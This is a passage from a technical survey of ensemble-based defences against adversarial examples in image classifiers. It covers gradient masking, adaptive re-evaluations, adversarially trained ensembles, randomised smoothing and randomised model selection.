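Besides ADP, Tramèr and colleagues re-tested two ensembles that seemed more promising. One, by Verma and Swami, uses error-correcting codes, a technique from telecommunications. Each class gets its own string of bits, and each member learns to predict one bit. The system picks the class whose string is closest to the members' outputs. For instance, if every pair of strings differs in at least five places, the system still picks the right class when two members get their bits wrong. Attacks should also transfer less between members, since each learns a different way of dividing the classes in two.

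Verma and Swami reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 57% at ε = 0.031 and nearly 40% at ε = 0.5. The second figure cannot be right. When pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker with a budget of 0.5 can turn every picture into the same grey square, and no classifier can label more than a tenth of those squares correctly if the ten classes are equally common. The attack must have missed adversarial inputs.

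This is gradient masking. The code passed each member's output through a sigmoid, which flattens out near 0 and 1, and then took logarithms twice, making the calculation so numerically unstable that the gradients were of little use. Tramèr and colleagues removed the sigmoid and the first logarithm and changed the loss, which brought accuracy below 20%. They then targeted each of the nine wrong labels in turn, with five random starts, and counted the attack as successful if any step of the search caused a misclassification. Accuracy fell below 5% at ε = 0.031.

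The other ensemble is EMPIR, the mixed-precision vote described earlier. One of its three networks is ordinary, and the other two store activations in 2 bits and weights in 4 or 2 bits. The developers hoped this difference would make the networks fail on different inputs. They reported 13.5% robust accuracy at ε = 0.1 after 40 steps of PGD, but Tramèr and colleagues' attack left only 1.5% at ε = 0.031. Every input within the smaller budget is also within the larger one, so true robust accuracy at ε = 0.1 can be no higher than 1.5%. The developers had accounted for the rounding when calculating gradients, but their search still missed adversarial inputs that the later attack found.

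The developers of twelve of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues attacked accepted that the attacks worked. The remaining team did not reply.

### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, built an ensemble out of a single network. It works as follows:

1. Make versions of the picture at four resolutions, from 32 pixels across down to 4. Add noise and small random shifts in position, contrast and colour to each, and stack them into one input.
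2. Run a ResNet-152 on the stack. Attach a simple linear classifier to each of many inner layers, so that every layer gives its own prediction.
3. Combine the predictions using a rule called CrossMax.

The second step is based on an experiment with an ordinarily trained ResNet-152. When an attack made the final layer classify a dog as a car, most inner layers still predicted "dog". Attacks on early layers seldom changed the predictions of late ones. Fort and Lakshminarayanan inferred that the layers could protect one another, but each of these attacks targeted only one layer.

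CrossMax is meant to stop one confident but fooled ensemble member from outweighing the others, as can happen with averaging. Suppose layers A, B and C each score a picture of a dog, and an attacker has fooled layer C.

| | Dog | Car | Frog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer A | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Layer B | 4 | 0 | −4 |
| Layer C (fooled) | 1 | 12 | 0 |
| Average | 3.3 | 4.7 | −1 |

Averaging picks "car". CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest score from its row, so no layer has more influence just because its scores are larger. It then subtracts the highest remaining score in each column, so no class wins because of one unusual layer. Finally, it takes the median of each column.

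| | Dog | Car | Frog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer A | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| Layer B | 0 | −4 | −4 |
| Layer C (fooled) | −11 | 0 | −8 |
| Median | 0 | −3 | −4 |

"Dog" wins, and it would still win if layer C scored "car" at 1,000. When layers differ in quality, the rule uses a chosen rank instead of the median, and the released code uses the third-highest score. The idea comes from Vickrey auctions, where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so an extreme bid does not set the price.

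Groups of three such self-ensembles reportedly reached robust accuracy of roughly 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 without adversarial training. The tests used AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong attacks, at the usual perturbation budget of 8/255. The CIFAR-10 figure rests on only 128 images. The best earlier CIFAR-100 defence on a public leaderboard had reached 42.7%.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan offered two more reasons to believe the result. When they allowed very large changes, attacks altered pictures in ways people could recognise, for instance by drawing an edge through a pear to make two apples. They argued that a model whose adversarial inputs look meaningful to people will also be robust. They also tested CrossMax with steps removed or reordered. In one such test at ε = 4/255, robust accuracy was 22% with both subtractions in the stated order, 4% with neither and 0% in the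 reverse order. They took a similar test on the full defence as evidence against gradient masking, but a rule that masks gradients will also score best in such a comparison.

### How the defence hid its gradients

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) first checked whether the original attack could have worked. They retrained the last layer to guarantee that every picture had a nearby picture with a different label, then ran the original attack. A sound attack would succeed every time, but this one succeeded on only 60% of pictures.

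A plot of the loss around a picture showed a surface full of spikes, mostly because the defence draws new noise and shifts each time it runs, so consecutive gradients belong to slightly different functions. The surface became much smoother when the random choices were fixed. An attacker can deal with the randomness by running the model many times on the same picture and averaging the gradients, a method called expectation over transformation.

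The small example also shows a separate problem that CrossMax causes. Because two layers rank "dog" first, its final score is exactly 0 and stays there under any small change. The final score for "car" depends only on layer A, so the gradient contains no information about how to raise "car" in layer B, even though fooling both B and C would change the answer. With plain averaging, every layer contributes to every step.

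Zhang and colleagues therefore replaced CrossMax with an average, attacked that version, and tested the resulting images on the real defence. The table shows robust accuracy as they added each improvement.

| Attack at ε = 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Made on the averaged version | 32.6% | 22.2% |
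| Gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps and draws, different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Combined with a second strong attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The fall from 54.0% to 32.6% shows that CrossMax had been masking gradients. If it had made the layers hard to fool at the same time, adversarial images made without it would have failed against the full defence.

The team used 100 images per dataset and repeated each test ten times. With so few images, the final figures could be off by about six points either way, which is small compared with drops of 51 and 34 points. Some of the successful perturbations were recognisable to people, such as one that gave a cat the features of a dog, while others were not. Meaningful-looking perturbations are common in attacks on robust models, but they also appeared here, even though this defence was not very robust.

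### A bug in the first re-evaluation

The first version of the re-evaluation wrongly reported almost no robust accuracy. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round limited its changes to within 8/255 of the previous round's output instead of the original picture. Over 20 rounds, a pixel could therefore change by up to 160/255.

Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, found the error when he tried to reproduce the result. He measured changes of about 16/255 after two rounds and 31/255 after four. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the mistake and published the corrected figures given above. They also added results from a separate evaluation by Schlarmann, Croce and Hein. The two attacks in the corrected report ended within three points of each other.

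In his note, Fort defends the idea but not the original number. He tested a stronger version that uses all 54 layers and found a preliminary robust accuracy of over 20% on CIFAR-100. This is consistent with the 13.6% that Zhang and colleagues found, because they attacked a smaller model trained with the released code. Both results suggest that some robustness remains, but well below the original 48%.

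Fort also questions whether every successful attack should count as an error. At a lecture in November 2024, he showed the audience two pictures that his attack had altered within the standard budget. Given a short list of possible classes, most people called the altered house a road and the altered sea a mountain, as the model had. If an attack changes what people see, a model that changes its answer to match has made no mistake. The evidence is thin, however, because it comes from two pictures and a short list of answers, and Fort does not measure how many attacks change what people see.

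### The case for many weak defences

The combinations that He and colleagues broke were small or relied on a few types of component. *ATHENA* argues that this is why they failed and proposes using many more components. Its ensembles contain up to 72 members for MNIST and 22 for CIFAR-100, each with its own image transformation.

An attacker tunes a perturbation to the exact pixels of an image, so rotating, compressing or blurring the image can make the attack fail. Different transformations stop different attacks. In one example, an ensemble member that rotated its input by 180° misclassified an image altered by a one-step attack, while a member that thickened the strokes classified it correctly. On CIFAR-100, ensembles with mixed transformations usually had lower error rates than ensembles that used only shifts or only rotations.

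There is good evidence that combining weak defences helps against attackers who know little about the system. When an attacker trained a surrogate on the ensemble's answers, the share of attacks that transferred was about a quarter lower on average than for an undefended model. When another attacker could only submit queries and see the labels, its adversarial images were about 1.4 to 16 times as far from the originals in ℓ2 distance as those made with the same number of queries against an undefended model.

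*ATHENA* tested a majority vote of 22 members against an attacker with full knowledge of the defence. The attacker targeted one member at a time, adding a small one-step perturbation each time, until enough members failed or the picture had changed too much. When the total change was limited to 5% of the picture's ℓ2 norm, the attack fooled the vote on 7.4% of CIFAR-100 pictures. When the limit was 27.5%, it fooled the vote on 71.8%, and an average of 18 members misclassified each of those pictures.

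*ATHENA* stresses that these attacks take more work and that the larger changes are easy to notice. The strongest took 34 seconds per picture, 170 times as long as an attack on the undefended model, but that is little obstacle to an attacker who needs only one picture. On MNIST, a detector adapted from Feinman's code flagged 89.8% of the attacks. However, the attacker did not try to evade it, and He and colleagues had found Feinman's detector easy to evade. Adding perturbations one member at a time is also weaker than a joint search.

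In *Where Does the Robustness Come from?*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2020) designed further attacks on these ensembles using MNIST. They split the 72 transformations into 14 reversible ones, such as shifts, flips and rotations, and 58 irreversible ones, such as blurring and compression. If the transformation is a rotation, an attacker can perturb the rotated picture and then rotate the result back.

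Members with reversible transformations shared many weaknesses. In *Where Does the Robustness Come from?*, PGD attacks on the member that saw unaltered digits fooled the others 66% of the time on average, at ε = 0.3. Transfer rates averaged only 8% and 2% for two attacks that minimise the perturbation, much as in the earliest digit experiments. Combining perturbations from all the members still reduced the ensemble's accuracy to about 20% with one of these two attacks and about 70% with the other.

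Ensembles with irreversible transformations kept about 50% accuracy against PGD, whichever aggregation rule they used. Adding members barely changed this, which goes against *ATHENA*'s main argument. Liao and colleagues conclude that the limited robustness comes mainly from the irreversible transformations, not from combining many models.

Even the 50% may be too high. The team tested these ensembles only with transferred attacks, since it could not map perturbations back through irreversible transformations. Tramèr and colleagues describe an attack that avoids this problem. It runs the real transformation on the picture but substitutes a similar, smooth function when computing the gradient. For a filter that only removes noise, the attacker can often compute the gradient as if the output equalled the input. This kind of attack would show whether irreversible transformations make the members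 robust or just hide their gradients.

### Tests for an ensemble claim

These cases suggest several tests that an ensemble should pass before anyone relies on its reported robustness:

1. Attack all the members together, including any preprocessing. If the aggregation rule uses a vote, a median or a ranking, also attack a version that averages the outputs, and submit the results to the real system.
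2. Average the gradients over many runs if the system is random. Increase the number of steps and restarts, and vary the step size, until accuracy stops falling.
3. Try attacks that work in different ways, including transferred inputs and searches that use no gradients. If one of these beats the white-box gradient attack, the defence is probably masking its gradients.
4. Raise the budget until accuracy falls to the level of guessing. At ε = 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 it has to, and if it does not, the attack is at fault.
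5. Retrain the last layer so that adversarial inputs certainly exist, and check that the attack finds them.
6. Compare the ensemble with its strongest member and with a single adversarially trained network. Tramèr and colleagues found that many defences combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone.
7. Save the attacked pictures and use a separate program to measure their distance from the originals and test them on the defence. Zhang and colleagues adopted this check after their own mistake.

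These tests are needed even after running a standard attack suite. AutoAttack, one such suite, fooled the multi-resolution ensemble on 52% of CIFAR-100 images, while the attack designed for that ensemble fooled it on more than 85%.

An accuracy figure is more believable if it hardly changes from one attack to another. In *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024), using 17 attacks instead of one changed the measured robustness of the top-ranked CIFAR-10 defences by no more than 1%.

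## Ensembles whose members are already robust

At the usual perturbation budget, adversarial training protected ensembles far better than diversity training did. A designer can therefore start from adversarially trained members and ask how much the extra members add. The term "ensemble adversarial training" has two meanings in the literature. It originally meant training a single model on attacks made against several others. Some later papers, including *Learning from Peers* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025), use it for the adversarial training of an ensemble's members.

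### One model trained on other models' attacks

In *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues aimed to fix a flaw in a fast form of adversarial training. Developers trained on one-step attacks because many-step attacks were too slow to generate for every ImageNet picture. A network can lower its loss on one-step attacks by becoming robust, but it can also do so by curving its loss surface near each picture so that a single gradient step does not produce an effective attack.

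The team found that the second had happened. The table gives error rates for Inception v3 when an attacker can change each pixel by up to 16 on the 0–255 scale. With either kind of training, the network misclassifies 22% of unaltered pictures.

| Attack on Inception v3 | Ordinary training | One-step adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| One step, white-box | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| One step, transferred from Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% |
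| Random step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |

An attack crafted on another network caused more errors than one crafted with full knowledge of the target, a sign of gradient masking. Starting with a small random step moved the search away from the sharply curved part of the loss surface and more than doubled the error rate.

For each batch of pictures, ensemble adversarial training attacks either the network in training or one of a few fixed, already trained networks, and replaces half of the batch with the resulting pictures. Training cannot weaken the attacks made on the fixed networks.

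This helped against transferred attacks. For Inception ResNet v2, a larger network, the highest error rate across twenty attacks from unfamiliar networks fell from 34.5% to 27.0%. The error rate on unaltered pictures was 20.2%. White-box attacks that used a random first step or many steps worked about as well as before.

The variety of the fixed networks contributed little. Training Inception v3 with three fixed networks instead of two lowered its highest error rate under transferred attacks only from 34.0% to 33.4%, and raised its error rate under a one-step white-box attack from 30.0% to 43.3%. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the main benefit came from generating the training attacks separately from the model being trained.

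Their model came first among 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 competition at NIPS, a machine-learning conference. It scored 95.3% on pictures the organisers had chosen to be easy. The team then published it, and most of the final entries built on it. The winner of the final used a different method, a filter that removes adversarial noise. It averaged 95.3% over all attacks but only 11.8% against the worst ones. The entry that did best against the worst attacks scored 53.6% on them. It randomly altered each picture before passing it to the published model.

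The theory behind the method limits the error under a future attack only if that attack is not much stronger than the ones used in training. Much stronger attacks soon appeared. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) reports fooling adversarially trained models, including some trained with this method, about 60% of the time. Its surrogates included other models trained with the method, which probably made the task easier. *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) used only ordinarily trained surrogates and fooled eight defences an average of 82% of the time.

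In a note added to their paper in April 2020, Tramèr and colleagues wrote that the best attack by then had cut the accuracy of their most robust ImageNet model to 22%. They judged that many-step adversarial training, which had become feasible on ImageNet, had superseded their results. *Improving Adversarial Transferability with Neighbourhood Gradient Information* (2024) reports success rates of 92.8% to 98.5% against adversarially trained models. Researchers still test new attacks on the 2017 models, as in *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks by an Input Transpose* (2025).

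### Training the ensemble as one model

Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues (2018), in *Strength in Numbers*, adversarially trained an actual ensemble. Let f̄ be the average of the members' probabilities. For each training picture x with label y, they ran a seven-step attack on f̄ to produce x̃, then adjusted all the members to reduce

L(f̄(x), y) + L(f̄(x̃), y)

The members had the same design and differed only in their random starting parameters. The team compared the joint method with several alternatives on CIFAR-10, using 500 steps of PGD at ε = 8 on the 0–255 scale.

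| Defence | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Two networks, ordinary training | 2% |
| One network, adversarial training | 44% |
| One wider network, adversarial training | 47% |
| Two networks, adversarially trained separately | 47% |
| Two networks, adversarially trained as one | 52% |

The wider network had about as many parameters as the pair. Its layers were 1.5 times as wide as the single network's, which multiplies both the parameters and the arithmetic in a convolutional layer by about 2.25. The wider network therefore used only slightly more compute than the pair. Two separately trained networks did no better than the wider one, but joint training added five points.

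Doubling the ensemble again, from two networks to four, helped much less. At the end of training, four jointly trained networks scored 53% under a 20-step attack, and two scored 52%. At the checkpoints the team selected as best, both ensembles scored 52%.

The five-point advantage may also be overstated. The team designed a stronger attack that averages the members' separate losses, which avoids a possible source of gradient masking in the averaged probabilities. This attack reduced the four-member ensemble's accuracy to 49.7%. When the ensemble averaged raw scores instead of probabilities, its accuracy under attack was 48.7%. The team did not report results for the stronger attack on the pair or the wider network.

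Joint training also produced members that are weak on their own. The four networks classified between 49% and 79% of unaltered pictures correctly, and between 24% and 44% when attacked individually. Together they reached 87.6% on unaltered pictures and 49.7% under attack. The training loss depends only on the members' average, so a member can do badly on pictures that the others classify well. Grefenstette and colleagues suggest that each member is more confident on the pictures where it is robust, and so has more influence on the average there, but they did not test this. Members like these would probably do badly under a majority vote, which ignores confidence.

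### Sharing out the difficult examples

Deng and Mu (2023), in *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense*, offer a theory of why two adversarially trained networks should outperform one. Adversarial training flattens the loss surface, which makes it harder for a network to separate two similar pictures from different classes, which they call an ambiguous pair. They prove that an ensemble of two networks has a lower expected error on these pairs than a single network, whether it averages the members' probabilities or takes the larger one for each class.

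Suppose there are only two classes, cat and dog, and a picture of a cat looks almost the same as a picture of a dog. Suppose also that each network gives the correct label the following probability.

| | Cat picture | Dog picture |
|---|---|---|
| Network 1, which leans towards "cat" | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Network 2, which leans towards "dog" | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Average | 0.625 | 0.625 |

Each network gets one picture wrong, but their average gets both right. If both networks leaned towards "cat", averaging would not help. If each leaned one way or the other at random, a single network would be wrong on half the pictures and the average would be wrong on a quarter.

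The theorem requires the networks to behave roughly like those in the example. Each network must have at least a 42.5% chance of classifying one picture of the pair correctly by a clear margin while mislabelling the other less confidently. The loss surface must also have limited curvature, which adversarial training tends to produce. The proof covers only two fully connected networks. More importantly for security, it concerns the error on a fixed set of pictures and doesn't cover an attacker who searches for new ones on which both networks favour the same wrong label.

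Deng and Mu's training method, interactive global adversarial training or iGAT, does use such a search. It refines an existing ensemble as follows:

1. Attack the whole ensemble to produce difficult pictures.
2. For each picture, rank the members by the probability they give the correct label.
3. Assign the picture to one member at random, with each rank half as likely as the one above it. With eight members, the best one receives the picture about half of the time and the worst about 0.4% of the time.
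4. Train that member on the picture, and penalise the most confident mistakes that any member makes on pictures the ensemble gets wrong.

Giving difficult pictures to members that already do well on them worked better than the alternatives. With an ensemble that used ADP, the method that rewards disagreement about wrong labels, accuracy under PGD was 46.3%, compared with 42.6% when the assignment was random and 41.3% when the weakest member was the most likely to receive each picture. Much as in the jointly trained ensemble, members seem to do better when they specialise than when each has to cover every weakness.

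The gains were uneven. On CIFAR-10, with eight ResNet-20s and ε = 8/255, iGAT raised the ADP ensemble's accuracy under AutoAttack from 35.5% to 40.4%, but DVERGE's only from 39.2% to 39.5%. On CIFAR-100, it lowered the accuracy of one of the four ensembles under AutoAttack. The paper's headline gain of "up to 17%" is a relative increase, from 39.6% to 46.3% under PGD. Since plain ADP had kept no accuracy at a third of the 8/255 perturbation limit, most of the ADP ensemble's original 35.5% presumably comes from adversarial training and not from ADP's diversity term.

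### Concentrating on pictures where the members disagree

Li and colleagues also look for the pictures that matter most to the ensemble. If two of three members disagree about a picture, the third decides the outcome. Their method, collaborative ensemble adversarial training or CEAT, therefore gives such pictures more weight when it trains the third member. The weight is

exp( μ · |p₁ − p₂| )

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the other two members give the correct label. With μ = 5, the weight is 1 when they agree and about 55 when one gives 0.9 and the other 0.1. It multiplies a term that penalises the third member for changing its output under attack. A similar term protects accuracy on unaltered pictures.

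An ensemble of three ResNet-20s trained this way had 51.75% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, compared with 47.71% for the best of six rival methods. It classified 85.7% of unaltered images correctly, 4.5 points more than that rival. On CIFAR-100, its robust accuracy was 27.7%, compared with 22.3%.

Experiments that removed parts of the method suggest that weighting by disagreement explains little of CEAT's lead. The starting point, which attacks the whole ensemble and gives each member its own optimiser, scored 56.4% under 20-step PGD. The best rival scored 51.4% under the same attack, so most of the lead came from the starting point. Penalising changes under attack without the weights raised the score to 59.7%, and adding the weights raised it to 60.5%. The complete method, which gives up some robustness to protect ordinary accuracy, scored 59.3%.

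Varying the architecture helped only slightly. Li and colleagues tested an ensemble of three networks with 20, 26 and 32 layers, and another of four identical ResNet-20s. Both scored about 53% under AutoAttack, roughly one percentage point more than three identical ResNet-20s. The deeper networks are also larger, so the mixed ensemble's gain may come from size rather than diversity.

The iGAT and CEAT papers do not compare their methods with a single larger network trained using the same amount of computation, so the 2018 experiment remains the closest test. The RobustBench leaderboard, which ranks published defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack, provides a rougher comparison. In 2024 its leading CIFAR-10 entries at this budget were large single networks with more than 70% robust accuracy. Some lower-ranked entries, such as MixedNUTS, were ensembles that paired a robust network with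 an ordinary one to recover accuracy on unaltered pictures. The leading scores show that a developer could gain much more from scale than any of these training methods had added. However, the leading networks used far more computation and training data than three ResNet-20s, so the comparison cannot settle which design is better with equal resources.

### Randomised smoothing as a vote

All the figures so far are upper estimates that a better attack could lower. A certified defence instead provides a proof that no allowed change will alter its answer. Randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed for ImageNet-scale networks in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), obtains the proof from a vote. The system makes many copies of the input, adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of each copy, classifies all the copies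 with one network, and returns the most common answer.

Let p be the probability that the network gives the winning answer on a noisy copy. With two classes, the answer cannot change within an ℓ2 distance of

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. R is the certified radius. At σ = 0.25, a winning share of 80% gives R = 0.25 × 0.84 = 0.21, and a share of 90% gives R = 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32.

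The formula follows from how little the noisy copies change when the input moves. Moving the input a distance d shifts the whole cloud of copies by d, and most of the new cloud still overlaps the old one. The worst possible network for the defender has a flat decision boundary at right angles to the movement. For that network, the winning share falls from p to

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ )

This share falls to one half at d = σ · Φ⁻¹(p), the certified radius. With p = 0.8 and σ = 0.25, a movement of 0.1 lowers the share to 67% at worst, so the answer stays the same.

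The proof covers every point within the radius, however an attacker finds that point. It therefore holds even against an adaptive attacker who knows the members, the noise level and the proof itself.

However, the guarantee is only that the answer will not change, and that answer may be wrong. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the system both classifies correctly and certifies at a given radius. The guarantee also applies to only one norm. An ℓ∞ attacker who changes all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture by 0.0058 moves it an ℓ2 distance of 0.32. An ℓ2 radius of 0.32 therefore covers ℓ∞ changes of only about 1.5 on the 0–255 scale, compared with the usual budget of 8. Attacks that make larger ℓ∞ changes may or may not succeed.

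There is also a small statistical risk, because nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network. The defender estimates it from a sample of noisy copies and uses a value that p exceeds with high confidence, such as 99.9%.

### Smoothing an ensemble

A designer can replace the single network with an ensemble. Every member classifies each noisy copy, and the system averages their outputs into one answer per copy. The vote over copies proceeds as before. The proof still holds because the ensemble counts as one classifier, so the ensemble can help only by raising p.

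Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, explain the benefit as a reduction in variance. The score that a network gives the correct class, minus the score of its closest competitor, goes up and down as the noise changes. Suppose that for each of k members this margin has mean m and standard deviation s over the noisy copies, and that any two members' margins have correlation c. The averaged margin has the same mean, but its variance is

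s² · (1 + (k − 1)c) / k

If the margins follow a normal distribution, the ensemble classifies a noisy copy correctly with probability Φ(m divided by the new standard deviation). Substituting this into the formula for the radius gives

R = σ · (m/s) · √( k / (1 + (k − 1)c) )

The square root is the same factor that determined how large a perturbation had to be to fool several linear models, except that the correlation between the members' responses to noise replaces the cosine between their gradients. Starting from p = 0.8 and R = 0.21, ten members with a correlation of 0.5 would raise p to 0.87 and R to 0.28. At that correlation, adding members without limit would raise R only to 0.30. Ten members would need a correlation of about 0.37 to reach p = 0.9 and R = 0.32.

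The same calculation shows that averaging does harm when the members' mean margin is negative. The members then misclassify most noisy copies of the input, and reducing the variance makes the ensemble misclassify even more of them.

In experiments by Horváth and colleagues, ensembles of 3 to 10 networks had an average certified radius 5% to 21% larger than that of their strongest member on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. A certificate often uses 100,000 noisy copies of a picture, so an ensemble of ten needs a million network evaluations. Spending those evaluations on a single network would help little, because 100,000 copies already determine p to within a fraction of a percentage point, and more copies would improve the estimate without raising p. Horváth and colleagues also reduced the number of copies by a factor of up to 55 when the defender needs a certificate only at a radius fixed in advance.

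### Diverse gradients and large margins

Yang, Li and colleagues (2022) found in *On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond* that ordinary ensembles improved certified robustness only marginally over a single model. They also proved that, for smooth models, diverse gradients and large margins are necessary and sufficient for an ensemble to be certifiably robust.

A simplified version for two classes shows why. Let m̄ be the ensemble's average margin at an input and ḡ the gradient of that margin. Suppose the average margin is β-smooth, in the sense used for TRS. Within a distance r, the margin can fall by at most r‖ḡ‖₂ + βr²/2. The answer is therefore certain to stay the same if

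‖ḡ‖₂ < m̄/r − βr/2

In the other direction, an attacker who moves a distance r straight against the gradient lowers the margin by at least r‖ḡ‖₂ − βr²/2. The ensemble can be robust at that distance only if

‖ḡ‖₂ ≤ m̄/r + βr/2

Large margins increase the right-hand side of both conditions. Diverse gradients shorten ḡ, as in the linear example. The gap between the two conditions grows with β, so we can learn little from them about a very jagged model. Randomised smoothing avoids this problem because averaging over Gaussian noise bounds β.

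Yang, Li and colleagues turned the conditions into a training method that rewards both properties. They reported higher certified robustness on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet than single models and earlier ensembles achieved. Diversity adds protection that no attack can remove, but it works together with smoothness and margin, and each member must still classify noisy images well.

### Proving that no input defeats every member

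Jonas and Evans (2020), in *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles*, certify ensembles without random noise. They check whether any single input within the budget makes all the members give the same wrong answer. If none does, a system that accepts only unanimous answers will not accept a wrong one within that budget.

The simplest way to prove that the members cannot all agree on a wrong answer is to certify that one of them cannot be fooled. This method fails to certify many safe inputs, because an attacker may be able to fool each member with a different picture but not all of them with the same one.

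Averaging the members' scores allows a better proof. If an altered picture makes every member score the same wrong class above the correct one, that class also has the higher average score. So if no allowed change can make the average choose a wrong class, none can make all the members agree on one. Since averaging is linear, Jonas and Evans could combine the members and the average into one large network and run an existing verification program on it. The program calculates a region containing every output the network could produce for the allowed inputs, and certifies the picture if the whole region lies on the correct side of the decision boundary. The region is larger than necessary, so the program sometimes fails to certify a safe picture, but it never certifies an unsafe one.

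They tested this on MNIST with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. To make the members differ, they trained each one to resist attacks only on certain digits, with one member per digit in the largest ensemble. The table gives the results for the best two-, five- and ten-member ensembles, using averaged scores.

| Members | Certified robust | Error on unaltered digits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.7% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 78.1% | 3.0% |
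| 5 | 85.3% | 1.7% |
| 10 | 85.6% | 1.5% |

Most of these members would be poor defences alone. The specialist for the digit 3, for example, was certifiably robust on 84.2% of 3s but on only 8.5% of all digits. Dividing the work this way let the ensemble certify 13 points more than a single network trained to resist every attack. Jonas and Evans did not test a single network as large as the ensemble, so some of the gain may come from size. Going from five members to ten added almost nothing.

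The aggregation rule had a large effect on what they could prove. For majority votes they tried to certify more than half of the members separately, and with five members this certified almost no pictures. That is unsurprising, because each member specialised in two digits, so only one was trained to be robust on any given picture, while the proof needed three. The majority votes may have been more robust than this method could show.

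Requiring unanimity reduced the ten-member ensemble's error on unaltered digits to 0.1%, but the system declined to answer on 9.7% of them. The certificate also counts a refusal as safe. An attacker who cannot cause a wrong answer may still be able to make the members disagree, which would stop the system from answering.

The method has been practical only for very small networks. The members had five layers each. Jonas and Evans also tried an exact verification program, but it was slow even on networks with two and three layers, and the 240 seconds allowed per picture were not always enough to find the smallest change that would fool the ensemble. Randomised smoothing works with much larger networks because it only needs to run them, but its guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty.

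## Choosing a model at random for each input

The ensembles described so far run every member on every input and combine the outputs. A randomised ensemble instead draws one member at random for each input and returns that member's output without revealing which member it used. All the members have to be in memory, but each input needs only as much computation as a single model. An attacker who knows every member still doesn't know which one will process a given input. The transformer and BiT pair that Mahmood and colleagues attacked worked this way.

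### The draw as a game

Suppose the defender has several members and draws member i with probability αᵢ. An attacker who adds the perturbation δ to an input x with correct label y succeeds with probability

Σᵢ αᵢ · 1[ fᵢ(x + δ) ≠ y ]

where 1[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if not. The attacker picks δ to make this sum as large as possible. The defender, who has to choose the probabilities first, solves

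min over α of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of Σᵢ αᵢ · 1[ fᵢ(x + δ) ≠ y ] ]

The goal is to minimise the adversarial risk, which is 1 minus the robust accuracy. *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the attacker has full knowledge of the models and their probabilities, but cannot see or influence which model is drawn.

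Choosing a model at random can be compared to playing matching pennies, a game in which two players each put down a coin and one wins if the sides match, the other if they differ. A player whose choice the opponent can predict always loses, but a player who chooses at random wins half the time. The defender is in the same position when an attacker can fool either of two models, but not both with the same perturbation.

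A computer can solve the game exactly if each side has only a few options. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) does this by applying linear programming to a table of known attacks and defences. The CIFAR-10 transfer rates given earlier provide a small example. An attack on the transformer always fools it and fools the BiT 44.7% of the time, while an attack on the BiT always fools it and fools the transformer 13.7% of the time. If the defender draws the transformer 39% of the time, both attacks succeed about 66% of the time, and any other probability makes one of them more successful.

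The solution can be wrong if the list of attacks omits a strong one. The first estimate for the transformer and BiT pair, for example, was too high because it left out attacks on both members at once.

### Random choice compared with a majority vote

Suppose an ensemble has three members and every possible attack fools exactly one of them. A majority vote never fails, because the other two members outvote the fooled one. Choosing a member at random, each with probability 1/3, fails a third of the time, when it picks the fooled member.

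If an attack makes two of the three members give the same wrong label, the majority vote is always wrong, but choosing a member at random still gives the right label a third of the time.

Repeated tries change the comparison. If the system makes a fresh draw each time and the attacker needs only one success, an attack that fools one member succeeds at least once in five tries with probability

1 − (2/3)⁵ = 0.87

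| Members fooled | Majority vote fails | Random choice fails, one try | Random choice fails, five tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of three | 0% | 33% | 87% |
| Two of three | 100% | 67% | 99.6% |

Whether an attacker can retry depends on the system. A spammer sends thousands of copies of a message, and each copy is a new try, but an attacker whose account is closed after one failure gets only one. The defender could use a secret key to fix which model answers each exact input, so that resubmitting it changes nothing, but the attacker could then alter one pixel slightly to have a model chosen again.

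Robust accuracy for a randomised ensemble normally means its accuracy averaged over the random choice of model, with the attacker allowed one attempt per input. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues define it this way, and note that other researchers allow several independent attempts. With unlimited attempts, the attacker succeeds on every input where at least one member is vulnerable, so the ensemble is no more robust than its weakest member.

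With two classes, a majority vote fails at most twice as often as a random draw from the same members. An attack that defeats the vote must fool at least half of the members, so it also defeats a random draw at least half the time. *Responsible AI (RAI) Games and Ensembles* (2023) relies on a bound of this kind to train a randomised ensemble and then turn it into a deterministic one, which always gives the same answer to the same input.

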